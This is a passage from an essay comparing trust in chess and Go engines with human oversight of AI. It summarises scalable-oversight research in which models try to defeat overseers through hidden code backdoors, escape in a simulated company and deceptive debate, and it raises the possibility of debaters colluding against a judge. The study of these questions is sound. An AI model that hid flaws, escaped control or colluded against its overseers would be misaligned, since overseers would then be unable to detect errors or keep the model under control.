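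But harmful mistakes also make it harder to learn when to defer. Chess players could test a doubtful move thousands of times without hurting anyone. If a hospital tested a machine by following its advice, patients would die before the hospital learned how far to trust it.

Engine users can also consult a second engine, as companies can a second AI system. This helps only if the two systems make different mistakes, and in Go several engines misjudged the same ring-shaped groups of stones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make strong systems expose each other's errors, for example by having two of them argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge.

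Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this and similar arrangements work as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared those ratings with its general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, which they used as a rough measure of intelligence.

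They first tried a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Very weak models played badly, and play improved with general ability until a model found the winning method, after which more ability made no difference. In a game like this, an overseer of modest ability can check a far more capable player. Chess endings with few pieces are similar for anyone who has the tables of solved positions.

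The other four games were harder to oversee. Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for an overseer whose general rating was 400 points lower:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As villagers, find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
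| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but its estimated success rate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins.

The rates also assume a chain of overseers, like the chain of teachers in the chess puzzles. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages works 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works 51 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages from lines fitted to their results, without running the chains, so the rates are projections.

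The trend matters more than the exact figures. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' success stayed level, which is what an overseer would want. In the code game, general ability helped the attackers more, because smarter attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, though they were no better at hiding one that did. The models were only following instructions to deceive, and two capable debaters might one day cooperate against the judge.

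*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with showing a weak judge only the answer, and with letting one model argue for its own answer. It finds that debate helps the judge reward a stronger model correctly, which could reduce the problem of weak teachers that Burns and colleagues studied. The paper also cites evidence that written critiques help people find flaws, although the models that write them sometimes invent flaws.

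### Keeping the machine out

Chess and Go organisers can also ban engines. People still play and watch tournaments where players may not use engines, even though the engines would play better. Someone who fears that AI will push people out of everything can reasonably take some reassurance from this.

A ban needs policing, however, because a little help goes a long way. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) tests a player with White who may consult an engine only a few times per game and chooses those moments well. Without help, White scores 0.51 points per game on average:

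| Moves with engine help | White's average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.91 |

Under the Elo formula, one such move is worth about 115 rating points and four are worth nearly 400. Four moves are also far too few to detect from a match rate. But the controls don't have to be perfect. Vazquez Nuñez noticed that in important online Go tournaments, cameras seemed to stop almost all cheating, although a determined cheat could easily have got around them. Threats and fair-play committees had achieved much less.

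Few other fields could copy the ban on engines. Chess spectators want to see a contest between people, so a stronger machine doesn't replace it. An accountant's clients want correct accounts, and most won't care who prepared them. A firm that refused to use AI would face the same pressure that Polgár described in chess, where players who didn't consult an engine fell behind those who did. Most jobs are therefore more like correspondence chess, which allows engines, than tournament chess.

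### Verdicts and proofs

An engine gives a player a move and a number, without the reasons behind them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) introduces QUEEN, a language model that chooses moves and explains them. Such explanations could help people learn, but they wouldn't necessarily help them catch errors. The paper treats a deep engine search as always right, so an explanation that agrees with the engine could fluently justify a mistake. In the tutoring experiment described earlier, written explanations made people more willing to accept advice whether or not it was right.

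A person can also ask the AI for something they can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines when a user can verify a model's answer through a series of checks without seeing how the model works. Whether this is possible depends on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the user makes a mistake in carrying one out.

Suppose that a check done correctly catches a false claim half the time, and that the overseer bungles one check in ten. Even if every bungled check lets a false claim through, a false claim passes ten independent checks only about once in 400 attempts. But if every bungled check rejects a true claim, and one rejection is enough to discard it, a true claim has only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten. Overseers therefore need checks they can carry out reliably, such as counting the liberties of a ring of stones in Go, which even a novice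 can do.

A machine-checked proof goes further, because a computer does all the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. It held that, for a formula with *n* variables, the number of steps any method needs grows at least like 2 to the power of *cn*, for some fixed positive number *c*. The exponent for OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is smaller than *cn* for any positive *c* once *n* is large enough.

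The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lance Fortnow, who studies such problems, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Scientific American writes in its report on another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid motion, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

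Fortnow accepted a machine's result without following the argument, much as a chess player defers to Stockfish, but he had a better reason to, because a program had checked the proof. KataGo shows the same confident estimate whether it has judged a position correctly or overlooked that a ring of stones is about to be captured. A proof with a false step, by contrast, fails the check, however clever or dishonest its author. The user still has to trust the checking program, but that program can be far simpler than the AI that found the proof.

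People can accept a result before they understand it. Within days of the announcement, two researchers had posted proofs meant to be simple, and Fortnow recommended one of them to readers who wanted to understand the argument. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month after the announcement. In chess, Roycroft had similarly accepted the computer's win with two bishops against a knight, then tried to make sense of its 23 mysterious moves.

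People still have to check that the computer proved the right thing. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the statement in Lean with the intended one and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also worked out, though the original paper didn't mention it, that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a formula. The proof settles a famous question, but someone who expected the algorithm to speed up real calculations would have misunderstood it.

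Engines have instead earned trust through their records, as Stockfish has with chess players. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. A record is good evidence about situations like the ones it covers, but much weaker evidence about situations an opponent has chosen because they are unusual. KataGo, for example, had an excellent record until another program searched for positions unlike those in that record.

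Most questions that overseers face are more like judging a chess middlegame than checking a 3-SAT solution. Nobody can state in Lean what makes a hiring decision or a business plan good, so nobody can use Lean to prove that one is good. Researchers are also trying to check AI systems by reading their internal activity, but their tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
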